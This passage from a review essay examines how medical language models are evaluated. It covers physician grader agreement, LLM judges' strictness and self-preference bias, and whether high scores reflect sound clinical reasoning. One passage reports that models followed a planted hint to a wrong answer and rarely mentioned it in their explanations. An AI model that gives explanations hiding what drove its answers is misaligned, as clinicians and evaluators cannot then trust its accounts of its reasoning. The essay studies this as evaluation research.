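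Other studies suggest that precise criteria help most with questions of fact. The rubrics in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tie criteria to published evidence. Three physicians who hadn't written the rubrics reached an average kappa of 0.81, each measured against a reference based on the other two. Their kappas were only 0.48 to 0.69 on whether a response applied the evidence properly to the patient. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated health summaries on several qualities. Their intraclass correlation (1 is perfect agreement, and about 0 is none) was 0.478 for use of context and −0.088 for whether the reasoning was "justifiable". The paper attributes the second figure to physicians' individual standards, but "justifiable" may also have been too vague to grade.

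Physicians disagree even when they have a reference answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to the same 200 questions. Each question was a flashcard with one missing phrase, and the physicians could see the correct phrase as they graded. The average kappa between two physicians was 0.612. They had no joint training, which probably lowered it. The four graders in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1* practised on 20 blood count reports until their kappa reached at least 0.7. Such training makes grades more consistent, but it may also teach the group a convention that outside physicians don't share.

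More graders help by averaging out individual reactions. If r is the agreement between single graders, the reliability of the average of k graders is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table applies it to HealthBench's approximate kappa and to the highest and lowest values from *CDTD-Agent*, in which 30 senior clinicians rated treatment recommendations for one diabetes patient on eight qualities.

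| Agreement between single graders | 2 graders | 5 graders | 30 graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (lowest in *CDTD-Agent*) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.36 (HealthBench) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 0.771 (highest in *CDTD-Agent*) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The formula predicts that going from two graders to five would make HealthBench's grades much more stable. On the quality that graders agreed on least in *CDTD-Agent*, though, even the average of 30 senior clinicians is unstable. HealthBench's data can't be used to test the prediction, because 94.1% of its cases have exactly two graders, and when two graders disagree there is no majority. The formula also treats disagreement as random error. If physicians fall into two groups with opposing views on a treatment, adding graders will produce a stable average that neither group would defend.

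The main argument for publishing the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus is that failures on agreed and disputed criteria mean different things. A model that fails a criterion on which all graders agree has probably made a mistake, but on a disputed criterion it may just have given an answer that only one of two physicians accepts. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest scoring the two kinds of case separately. Their data support this, since nothing they tried could identify the disputed cases in advance. Their best predictor used features such as response length and scored 0.58 on a scale where guessing scores 0.50. Researchers therefore have to pay at least two graders per case to find the disputes, and reporting them then adds almost no expense.

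### Which physicians should set the standard?

Physicians have two jobs in these studies. Some write the answers that researchers compare with a model's, and others grade.

For the first job, it matters a great deal whether clinicians may look things up, as Microsoft's 2026 study showed. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) let nine primary care physicians use their usual references but not AI. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) had nine junior, intermediate and senior clinicians diagnose rare diseases from the patient's record alone, which tests their memory as well as their reasoning.

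In the primary care study, only one physician answered each of the 200 scenarios, so a poor answer could be due to a hard scenario or to that physician performing worse than usual. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) collected 2,133 responses from 237 physicians at 91 institutions, enough to show how much physicians differ over the same patient.

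Specialists know the disease best, but generalists may know better what a family doctor can do with a model's advice. Earlier evaluations of AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, used specialists. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) used 20 primary care physicians instead, on the grounds that they were more suitable peers for judging primary care by video. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) took questions from physicians in 30 specialties and had physicians grade answers in their own field. Both choices match the graders to the people who would use the system, which seems a better rule than always preferring specialists.

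In the HealthBench grades, working within one's specialty made no detectable difference to disagreement. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that person graded, so they could easily have missed an effect. Philipp and colleagues let physicians decline cases outside their knowledge instead of entering a guess as a grade. Physicians declined more often on questions they considered harder.

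In *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026), language models played a panel of specialists discussing a patient, and six physicians rated the resulting reports on 110 NEJM cases. The study matched graders to cases more closely than most studies do, as each physician saw only cases in their own field. The physicians didn't know which version of the system had written a report. They scored eight qualities from 0 to 3. Inventing a clinically important finding earned a 0 for accuracy, and any conclusion that relied on that finding could score at most 1.

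The physicians' ratings were then used to calibrate an LLM judge. On cases held out for checking, the judge's ratings differed from individual physicians' ratings by an average of 0.78 points, and by 1.67 points on the quality of the final conclusion. An error of 1.67 points is large on a three-point range, but the main results don't include how much the physicians differed from each other. The judge may be poor at assessing conclusions, or the physicians may have disagreed about them too. Disagreement among the physicians is plausible because this one score combines clarity, evidence, certainty and agreement with the published diagnosis.

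Buckley and colleagues warn that when a small panel of graders comes from one institution, it is unclear whether other graders would reach the same result. In their own collection, physicians agreed on 67% to 95% of scores, depending on the task. Good care also depends on what is available locally. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, evaluators judged AI advice given in Kenyan clinics mainly by Kenya's national guidelines, which the researchers supplied. A second evaluator regraded a random 10% of cases to check consistency, which any study with single graders could do with little extra work.

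Shi and colleagues recruited far more widely for a multicentre study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2026, in which more than 400 physicians rated language models on real, anonymised cases. Bokov and colleagues report that these ratings differed substantially from those of matched AI evaluators. A few eccentric graders are unlikely to explain the gap, given so many physicians from several centres. But the size of the gap doesn't show whose ratings were better, and even a large panel can miss the same things. The lung cancer study compares two physicians with each other and with a consensus of AI judges, and treats neither side as the reference.

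## Can a language model replace the physician as grader?

LLM judges have done best when grading against something an expert wrote. With that help, the best of them agree with physicians about as closely as physicians agree with each other. But a judge that does well on one task can do badly on another, and two leading judges have scored the same responses 17 points apart. So physicians can hand over most of the grading, but they still have to grade a sample of responses for every new task, because that is the only way to measure how far a judge's scores are from theirs.

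### Judges that came close

MedThink-Bench is a set of 500 difficult exam questions for which ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning step by step. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) had twelve models from 2024 and 2025 explain their answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then graded each explanation by checking the experts' steps one at a time to see whether the explanation supported them. An explanation that supported six of eight steps scored 0.75.

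Medical professionals scored the same explanations, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) When GPT-4o-mini had to identify the required steps itself, the correlation fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and its scores became far too high. The professionals gave the medical model Med42-70B an average of 0.453, while the judge gave it 0.482 with the experts' steps and 0.823 without them. This is probably because the judge can't mark down an explanation for omitting a step that it hasn't identified as necessary.

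The paper describes the professionals' scoring in two ways. According to one description, they looked for the same written steps as the judge. If they did, part of their agreement with the judge comes from using the same list.

The judge finished in 52 minutes and cost about 80 cents, while the professionals needed 62 hours. Experts still have to write the reasoning for every question, but only once, regardless of how many models are tested. The judge also has to be capable enough to follow its instructions. Larger judges scored Llama 3.3 70B's explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small Llama models scored the same explanations between 0.70 and 0.89.

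Philipp and colleagues tested nine judges in early 2026 on MedQADE, their set of German flashcard answers. They compared each judge with the consensus of all ten physicians and, for a fair comparison, each physician with the consensus of the other nine. Physicians averaged a kappa of 0.709 against that consensus, higher than the 0.612 between pairs of physicians, because a consensus evens out individual quirks. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694, and the other eight ranged from 0.327 to 0.616.

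If the researchers had compared Gemini 3 Flash's 0.694 with the 0.612 between pairs of physicians, the judge would have appeared to beat the doctors. The task was also easy to grade, since each answer filled only one gap in a sentence.

### How a judge can agree with physicians and mark ten points too low

In *MedRealMM*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 5,620 real consultations at a Chinese internet hospital, where patients send photographs and test reports along with their messages. A model writes the doctor's next reply, and a judge grades it against a rubric for that case. To check the judging, the researchers had three models and a panel of physicians grade Claude Opus 4.7's replies to 200 of the cases, using the same 1,797 criteria.

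| Grader (2026) | Agreement with physicians (AC1) | Score given to Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | | 59.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.83 | 52.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.82 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 49.3 |

Like kappa, AC1 corrects for chance agreement, but it is less affected when one verdict is much more common than the other. All three judges agreed well with the physicians, but GPT-5's score was ten points lower than theirs.

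An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a rubric has 100 criteria worth one point each, and physicians mark 60 of them as met. Two judges each disagree with the physicians on ten criteria:

| | Strict judge | Balanced judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria that only the physicians marked as met | 10 | 5 |
| Criteria that only the judge marked as met | 0 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
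| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Score given (physicians: 60) | 50 | 60 |

The strict judge has a slightly higher kappa, but its score is ten points too low. Kappa reflects how often the judge and the physicians disagree, while the score depends on whether those disagreements cancel out. Correlation may not reveal the error at all. If physicians give five responses 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 points and a judge gives each response ten points less, the correlation is still 1.

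In MedRealMM, the model judges disagreed with physicians mostly on positive criteria, where GPT-5's AC1 was 0.77, compared with 0.92 on negative criteria. The judges credited replies with doing something useful less often than physicians did. They also agreed with each other (0.87 to 0.89) more than with the physicians, so adding a second or third judge would not have shown that they were all stricter than the physicians.

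A ten-point error that applies equally to two models doesn't change which ranks higher, but the error may not be the same for doctors. In MedRealMM's main results, the treating doctors' original replies rank above every model's, but the physicians checked the judges only on Claude's replies. If the judges are more or less strict with doctors' writing than with Claude's, the gap between doctors and models could be larger or smaller than it looks.

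The error can exceed ten points. *MAM-AI* (2026), an evaluation of a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested five judges on 6,853 HealthBench verdicts. Physicians had marked 77% of the criteria as met. GPT-5's figure was nearly 19 points lower, while that of the judge the researchers chose was only 3.8 points lower. They also checked each judge separately on the criteria physicians had marked as not met, to detect judges that mark nearly everything as met.

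### Three leading judges on five tasks

Each of these checks covers a single task. GRAND-ROUNDS, which Buckley and colleagues released in September 2026, can be used to test the same judges on several. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to responses from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. Nearly all the scores come from seven earlier studies. Besides the NEJM, NEJM Healer, Grey Matters and Boston emergency cases, it includes the "landmark" cases from Goh's trial on diagnosis. The 19-point rubric for the landmark cases gives credit for possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

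The judges received only the published rubrics as guidance. In the table, a judge agrees with the physicians if its score differs from theirs by at most one point on the Bond scale, or by at most 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases (Bond scale) | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% |
| Emergency cases (Bond scale) | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% |
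| NEJM Healer (R-IDEA) | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| Landmark cases (19 points) | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% |
| Grey Matters (management) | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% |

No judge matched the physicians on every task. Claude agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other on the emergency and Healer cases, but it reached only 28% on the landmark cases, compared with 68% for Gemini. On Grey Matters, all three judges did much worse than the physicians.

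Their average scores also differed. For the landmark cases, physicians gave 74% of the available points, Gemini 74%, GPT-5 59% and Claude 57%. The 17-point gap between Gemini and Claude is more than twice the 6.5-point benefit physicians got from GPT-4 in the Grey Matters trial. No single correction would fix a judge's scores on every set of cases. Claude was the strictest of the three on the NEJM cases but more lenient than the physicians on the emergency cases, giving 82% where they gave 78%.

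The percentages in the table make the judges look somewhat better than they are. A judge that gave 4 points on the Bond scale wherever physicians gave 5 would count as agreeing every time, although its average would be 20 percentage points too low. Where several physicians had graded a response, the researchers also compared the judges with the physicians' final or average score, but they compared physicians only with each other. MedQADE shows how much easier it is to agree with a consensus than with one colleague.

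### Training a judge on a panel's scores

Buckley and colleagues trained a judge, PrecepTron, to imitate physician graders. They built it from an open model, Qwen3-32B, by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added weights, in this case a separate set for each rubric. They trained on 20% of the cases for most tasks and on two cases for each of the two tasks with fewer than ten, so the training sets ranged from 2 to 46 cases per task. They trained the landmark judge on 93 scored responses, whereas ClinConsensus used 52,209 physician decisions to train its judge.

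| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases | 82% | 92% | 92% |
| Emergency cases | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| NEJM Healer | 76% | 81% | 77% |
| Landmark cases | 46% | 61% | 67% |
| Grey Matters | 72% | 80% | 95% |

Training added between 4 and 15 percentage points. On two of the five tasks, PrecepTron agreed with the physicians more often than the averaged scores of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 did, and on the other three it agreed equally often. It can run on a single high-end graphics processor inside a hospital, so patients' records don't have to go to an outside company.

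Kappa is less flattering on two tasks. For the emergency cases, training raised agreement but lowered kappa from 0.68 to 0.60. On Grey Matters, PrecepTron's kappa was 0.78, while all three of the leading judges had at least 0.86. (This version of kappa counts a large disagreement more heavily than a small one.)

A trained judge can easily learn to give everything a high score, because most of the physicians' scores are high. To counter this, the researchers repeated the low-scoring examples during training. Without this step, agreement on the Healer cases hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51.

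Putting the physicians' scores into the prompt worked less well than training. Adding five graded examples to the instructions lowered Qwen3-32B's agreement on the Healer cases from 76% to 67%. An automatic method for rewriting the instructions lowered its agreement on Grey Matters from 72% to 63%, and neither approach helped consistently. But the researchers tested both approaches only with Qwen3-32B. A leading model might make better use of the same examples, and good instructions can help a lot, as Microsoft's detailed scale did for o3.

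PrecepTron also rescored the responses from five published studies, leaving out the cases it had trained on, and its scores led to the same main findings. This is good evidence that a model can learn how a panel grades, but little evidence that the panel graded well, because PrecepTron learned from the same physicians whose conclusions it reproduced.

If the physicians on the panel grade leniently, the model judge will therefore do the same. One NEJM patient had a hole between the gullet and the sac around the heart, a complication of a procedure for an irregular heartbeat. After reading only the opening words of the case, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and two kinds of irregular heartbeat. PrecepTron gave this list 5 out of 5 on the Bond scale. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that it may reflect the physicians' leniency, but a strict grader would be unlikely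 to give even a 4 to a list that never mentions the hole.

Researchers could use the same property to test how much a published result depends on who did the grading. They could train one judge on generalists' scores and another on specialists', then grade the same responses with both.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that American physicians had asked while caring for patients. The same models then ranked the answers to each question from best to worst without knowing which model had written which. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed it. All eight judges favored their own answers, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest. The preference persisted when the judges had no rubric, and it weakened only slightly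 when they could see the names. The preference was about half as large in simulated consultations.

Rankings are a good way to measure a judge's bias towards its own answers because moving one answer up means moving another down. Scores are harder to interpret because a judge that is lenient towards every answer will also score its own highly. In MedQADE, four of five judges accepted their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families accepted the same answers, but the analysis doesn't correct for general leniency.

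Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own failures on HealthBench with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 1.54 times as often. Of the other eleven judges, five were also easier on themselves, one was neutral and five were harder on themselves. The researchers had no physicians' verdicts for these answers, so they counted a pass as wrong when the majority of five judges disagreed with it.

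GPT-5 graded its own HealthBench answers about four points higher than that majority did. A bias of this size could change which of two models ranks higher when their scores are close. When GPT-5.4 graded HealthBench Professional in April 2026, its own score was only 1.1 points above Claude Opus 4.7's, although nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 has the same bias.

Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference in Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 on four of their five tasks and found no systematic sign of it. The rubrics may explain the difference, since checking whether a list contains a disease requires less subjective judgment than ranking eight good answers. Consistent with this, the bias in HealthBench was stronger for communication than for accuracy. But Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference on programming tests that a computer can mark as passed or failed, so precise criteria do not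 always prevent it.

Some of this bias may come from mistakes the judge shares with the model it grades, rather than from a preference for familiar prose. A model that gives a wrong answer on a test will probably accept the same answer when grading. A panel of judge models from several companies reduces the bias, but Pombal and colleagues found that some remains. In MedQADE, the best panel of five judges had almost exactly the same kappa as Gemini 3 Flash alone.

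Judges also reward length and familiar wording. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers kept high scores even after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, the judge relied on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response. Such a judge might pass an answer that names the breathless woman's clot but recommends the wrong drug.

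### Judges that never decline, and judges that change

Physicians in MedQADE could decline to grade an answer, and the typical physician did so for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The nine language model judges had the same option, but seven of them declined to grade at most 0.51% of answers overall. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges that agreed best with the physicians, never declined.

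A model can reasonably decline to grade less often than a physician, because it has read about every specialty, while a neurologist may be asked to mark a question about skin disease. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% of answers, and none of those grades came with a warning. The two judges that declined most often, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, were also the least accurate, and they declined about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

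Researchers could send a response to a physician whenever two judges disagree about it. That would catch many errors that only one judge makes but miss the ones that judges share, like the strictness in MedRealMM.

The judge can also change between studies. Philipp and colleagues requested Gemini 3 Flash through a label that points to Google's latest model of that type, so the same request could later reach a different judge. They recorded which version the label pointed to in March 2026, and warn that their results apply only to the versions they tested.

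Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping an older grader. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1, to grade the AI-written summaries that Google showed above its search results in September 2026. They first rechecked the grader on 3,000 responses that physicians had already graded. Its macro-F1 was 0.707 against the physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.681 between physicians. The newer GPT-5 would probably have given lower scores, since it was a strict grader in the Zanzibar study.

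Using the same judge model every year keeps scores comparable, but the models it grades may eventually far surpass it in medical knowledge. Switching to a newer judge loses that comparability, as the treatment results on MedR-Bench showed.

### Models that write and mark each other's questions

MedEvalArena takes physicians out of almost the whole process. Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had six leading models of late 2025 write difficult multiple-choice questions. All six, including the model that wrote the question, then judged whether it was logical and medically accurate, and at least four had to approve it on both counts. Each model kept writing until it had 50 accepted questions, and then all six took the 300-question exam. The models judged questions instead of free-text answers, but the experiment shows what happens when models set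 the standard for each other.

| Model (October–November 2025) | Its questions that the judges accepted | Its own answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0% | 88.3% |

The models answered questions about equally well, with no statistically significant differences. They differed far more in how many of their own questions the judges accepted. Prem and colleagues suggest that writing a sound question may be a better test of medical reasoning than answering one.

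That depends on whether the judges were right. Five physicians reviewed 90 of the accepted questions and flagged 17 as possibly wrong or illogical. Another physician, who could consult the AI search tool OpenEvidence, upheld the original answer to all 17. No physician reviewed the rejected questions, so some of DeepSeek's 67 rejections may have been good questions that the judges misjudged.

The judges' ratings also depended on whether they could answer the questions themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 was 33 percentage points more likely to give a question the top mark for accuracy if it had answered that question correctly. Three other models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 17 to 29 points. The analysis compared different judges on the same question, so badly written questions can't explain the gaps. More likely, a judge that gets a question wrong treats the answer key as wrong.

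Stricter acceptance rules don't help with this. The six models averaged 91.2% on the 232 questions to which most judges gave the top mark, and 98.3% on the 79 to which every judge did. Requiring unanimous approval therefore selects questions that are easy for models, and is especially likely to exclude questions that expose a mistake they all share.

There was little evidence that judges favoured their own questions. The estimated advantage ranged from 0 to 11 percentage points, and no estimate remained significant after correction for testing several models.

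### What to check before trusting automated grades

Many studies still say little about their judge. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Individual*, used GPT-4o-mini for all the rubric scores of Aegle, a system in which several AI agents interview a patient and write up the case, and describe a small human check in an appendix. GPT-4o-mini is also the judge that did so well in MedThink-Bench, but only when it had an expert's reasoning to grade against. Buckley and colleagues warn that validating a judge on someone else's task doesn't carry over to a new one. Their protocol and the errors in these studies suggest that a paper should report:

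- **Physicians' grades for a sample of the same task.** The protocol suggests 50 to 100 responses, with at least two physicians for each. The sample has to include poor responses, because a judge that has only been tested on good ones may approve everything. If the researchers train or adjust the judge, they need to test it on different cases.
- **The average gap between the judge's scores and the physicians'.** This should be separate for each model, and for human answers if the study compares models with doctors.
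- **How well the physicians agree with each other**, measured in the same way as the judge's agreement with them.
- **Results for each criterion or quality.** Bokov and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best of five judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that is reliable on completeness may be unreliable on safety.
- **Tests for known biases**, at least towards long answers and the judge's own family. A second judge from a company with no model in the comparison is a cheap way to see whether the ranking survives.
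- **The exact version of the judge, its instructions and the date.** Publishing the responses too lets others grade them again.

Running the same judge twice doesn't show whether its scores agree with those of human graders. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

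A sample of 100 responses can reveal a large error in the judge's scores but not a small one. Suppose the difference between the judge's score and the physicians' has a standard deviation of 20 points across responses. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is then about four points either way, or wider if the responses come from only a few cases. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point error like GPT-5's in MedRealMM, but not to rank two models whose scores are a point apart.

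Researchers who have measured the gap can also correct for it. Agnoli and colleagues did this for another automated grader in their study, which checked whether web pages supported the statements that cited them. People reviewed 100 of its verdicts and disagreed with 19, 16 of which were too strict, so the researchers published a corrected figure alongside the original. The same correction would work for a rubric score only if the judge were equally strict with every model it graded.

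## Does a high score show that the reasoning was sound?

Neither a high score for the diagnosis nor a high score for the reasoning shows on its own that the model reasoned soundly. A model can guess the right diagnosis, and a written argument that satisfies the grader may not be what produced the answer. This is true even when the judge agrees perfectly with physicians, because it can grade only what the model has written.

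Models sometimes reach the right diagnosis without the clinical evidence for it, and their explanations can leave out what influenced their answers. GPT-5 correctly diagnosed a difficult journal case after reading only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". In another study, three leading models of 2025 chose a wrong answer about four times in five when a hint pointed to it, and two of them almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations.

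### Four possible outcomes

Reasoning is sound if it starts from true facts about the patient and reaches a conclusion that those facts support. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, similarly distinguishes the "reasoning outcome", which is the conclusion, from "reasoning behaviour", which is the logic that leads to it. A right or wrong answer can come from sound or unsound reasoning, so there are four possible combinations.

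One exam question in *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) illustrates two of them. A 22-year-old man's lips and tongue swell after a football hits him in the face. He has had similar symptoms before and has no rash.

- **Right answer, sound reasoning.** A physician's explanation says that repeated swelling after minor injuries suggests hereditary angioedema, in which the body lacks a protein that limits swelling. The physician therefore chooses fresh frozen plasma, which contains the protein.
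- **Wrong answer, unsound reasoning.** Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, chose adrenaline because it can reduce swelling quickly. Its explanation mentions that plasma can help in the hereditary form, but doesn't connect that form with the man's earlier attacks.

The other two examples come from an experiment in which Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first words of a case.

- **Right answer, unsound reasoning.** For the 19-year-old woman, GPT-5's first suggestion was anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that a tumour of the ovary can trigger. She did have it, but her age and sex are no reason to prefer it to the many more common causes of a hospital stay.
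- **Wrong answer, sound reasoning.** A 63-year-old woman told her doctor that she was increasingly tired and didn't feel normal. GPT-5 suggested an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency from hidden bleeding, and depression. She had pernicious anaemia, in which the body can't absorb vitamin B12, but the three suggestions were sensible with so little information.

Most grading methods have trouble with the two mixed outcomes:

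| Grading method | Right answer, unsound reasoning | Wrong answer, sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the diagnosis | Full marks | No marks |
| R-IDEA | High marks if the write-up cites enough findings, even false ones | High marks |
| MedR-Bench's step scores | Lower factuality if the stated facts are false | High factuality, but lower completeness |
| Rubric of weighted criteria | Points for the answer, fewer for the rest | Points for the rest, none for the answer |
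| The rubric that Jiang and colleagues proposed | Separate scores for facts and reasoning | Credit if the differential fitted the information available |

A weighted rubric can give both responses the same total, so readers need the results for each criterion to tell the responses apart. In theory, the proposed rubric handles the mixed outcomes best, but nobody has tested it.

A thorough response isn't necessarily accurate. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of long expert documents in nine fields, including medicine, in which models covered more than two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists. But the best model's F1 score was 33.4 out of 100, and coverage correlated only weakly with accuracy.

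Graders can classify the reasoning behind wrong answers fairly consistently. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, raters sorted 928 wrong diagnoses from seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, by type of error, with a kappa of 0.859 for their agreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misinterpreted a key clue in 54.7% of its errors and ignored one in 39.1%, and none came from a lack of knowledge. But this analysis covers only wrong answers, so it can't show how often a model ignored a key clue and was still right. Key clues are also easier to identify once the diagnosis is known.

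### Good final diagnoses after poor differentials

One way to check the reasoning behind a correct final diagnosis is to grade the earlier steps separately. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 21 models mentioned earlier, which range from GPT-4o to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. Each model answered questions on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and each case was run three times. The questions cover the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous points. Each question has a list of options, several of which can be correct. Medical students matched the models' free-text replies to these options, and one student scored each reply.

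HealthDay (2026) reports that all 21 models failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but less than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, instead reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time.

The figures probably differ because the replies were scored in different ways. For the failure rates, a reply counted as a failure unless it included every correct option and no incorrect one. The study's accuracy figures appear to give partial credit, since final diagnosis was only about 21 percentage points more accurate than the differential, whereas the failure rates are at least 40 points apart.

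Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model is more likely to fail questions with more options. Suppose a model judges each option correctly 85% of the time, and its errors are independent. It would fail 39% of questions with three options (1 − 0.85³) and 80% of questions with ten (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If the differential questions have longer lists of options, much of the gap in failure rates could come from the scoring. The 21-point gap in accuracy is better evidence of a real weakness.

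The failure rate also can't establish Rao and colleagues' conclusion that the models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, because a model that lists one disease too many fails just like a model that lists only one. The study had no physicians for comparison, so we don't know how many physicians would pass under the same rule. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, which may have lowered the scores of some of the newer models.

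Rao and colleagues combined the five accuracy figures into a score called PrIME-LLM, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs. They plotted the figures on a five-sided chart and divided the area of the resulting shape by the area for a perfect model. Scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4, a wider spread than the 0.81 to 0.90 for plain accuracy. Most of the extra spread arises because the score is an area, which grows with the square of the accuracy figures when they rise in proportion. A model with 81% accuracy on all five would score 0.66, and one with 90% would score 0.81. Rao and colleagues say the score shows differences that accuracy hides, but the two measures rank the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.98).

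The study does show that a good final diagnosis score is little evidence of how well a model handled the earlier steps. The models received the next set of findings even if they had failed the differential, so by the end they had information that a poor choice of tests might never have produced. In MedR-Bench, models that were given every result also diagnosed well but left out many of the reference steps.

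### What GPT-5 could do with forty words

In the experiment with partial cases, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 longer and longer openings of 50 NEJM cases, at first adding 10 tokens at a time. Their trained judge, PrecepTron, graded each answer. The cases were published from 2025 onward, after GPT-5's training data ended, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have memorised them.

A typical case presentation has about 1,080 words. Given 50 tokens (about 40 words) or fewer, GPT-5 ranked the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 21 of the 50 cases (the 42% mentioned earlier), but in its top three in only seven (14%).

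Lenient scoring accounts for much of the 42%, since two-thirds of the successes disappear when only the first three diagnoses count. The remaining seven include at least one doubtful success, the case of the patient with the hole in the esophagus, which PrecepTron graded leniently.

The landmark cases from Goh's trial on diagnosis are a clearer example of a high score without a correct diagnosis. GPT-5 reached at least 80% of the 19 points on all four cases after 50 tokens or fewer. In three of them, the list of three diagnoses that earned this score didn't include the right one. One of the three is the tired woman with pernicious anaemia. Another is a man with low stamina and weight loss, who had multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, while GPT-5 suggested depression, a hidden cancer (probably of the bowel) and heart failure. The rubric gives most of its credit for the quality of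 the reasoning, so a high score for a wrong diagnosis isn't necessarily a mistake. But GPT-5 had seen too little of either patient to weigh much evidence for or against anything. (PrecepTron agreed with physicians least often on the landmark cases, so some of these marks may be too high.)

Some questions also give away much of the answer. GPT-5 saw only the start of one Grey Matters management case, "A 50 year-old woman with alcoholic cirrh". But the question was whether to perform a paracentesis and a thoracentesis, which drain fluid from the belly and the chest, so a doctor can infer from the question alone that she has fluid in both places. GPT-5 recommended the paracentesis, which is standard for a hospital patient with cirrhosis and fluid in the belly, and its answer scored at least 80% of the maximum.

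In other cases, the opening words contain real clues. One case introduces a 53-year-old man with a badly weakened heart and a bulge at its tip. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis second. It was Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can cause both problems. A good cardiologist might have thought of it just as quickly. Buckley and colleagues accept that pattern recognition is an important part of clinical reasoning.

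The case of the 19-year-old woman suggests another explanation: a model may have learned what kinds of cases a journal publishes. The phrase "admitted to this hospital" is typical of NEJM cases, and the journal rarely publishes straightforward cases of appendicitis. Anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis is therefore a reasonable guess for an NEJM case, but it would be a poor guess for a 19-year-old arriving at a hospital.

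All of these explanations probably contribute. The experiment can't separate them, but it shows that a score on the full case can include points the model would have earned without most of the text. Researchers could publish scores for the first 40 words and the whole case side by side, much as kappa accounts for chance agreement. Buckley and colleagues recommend changing the information over time and giving credit when a model revises its answer appropriately.

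### Taking away the evidence

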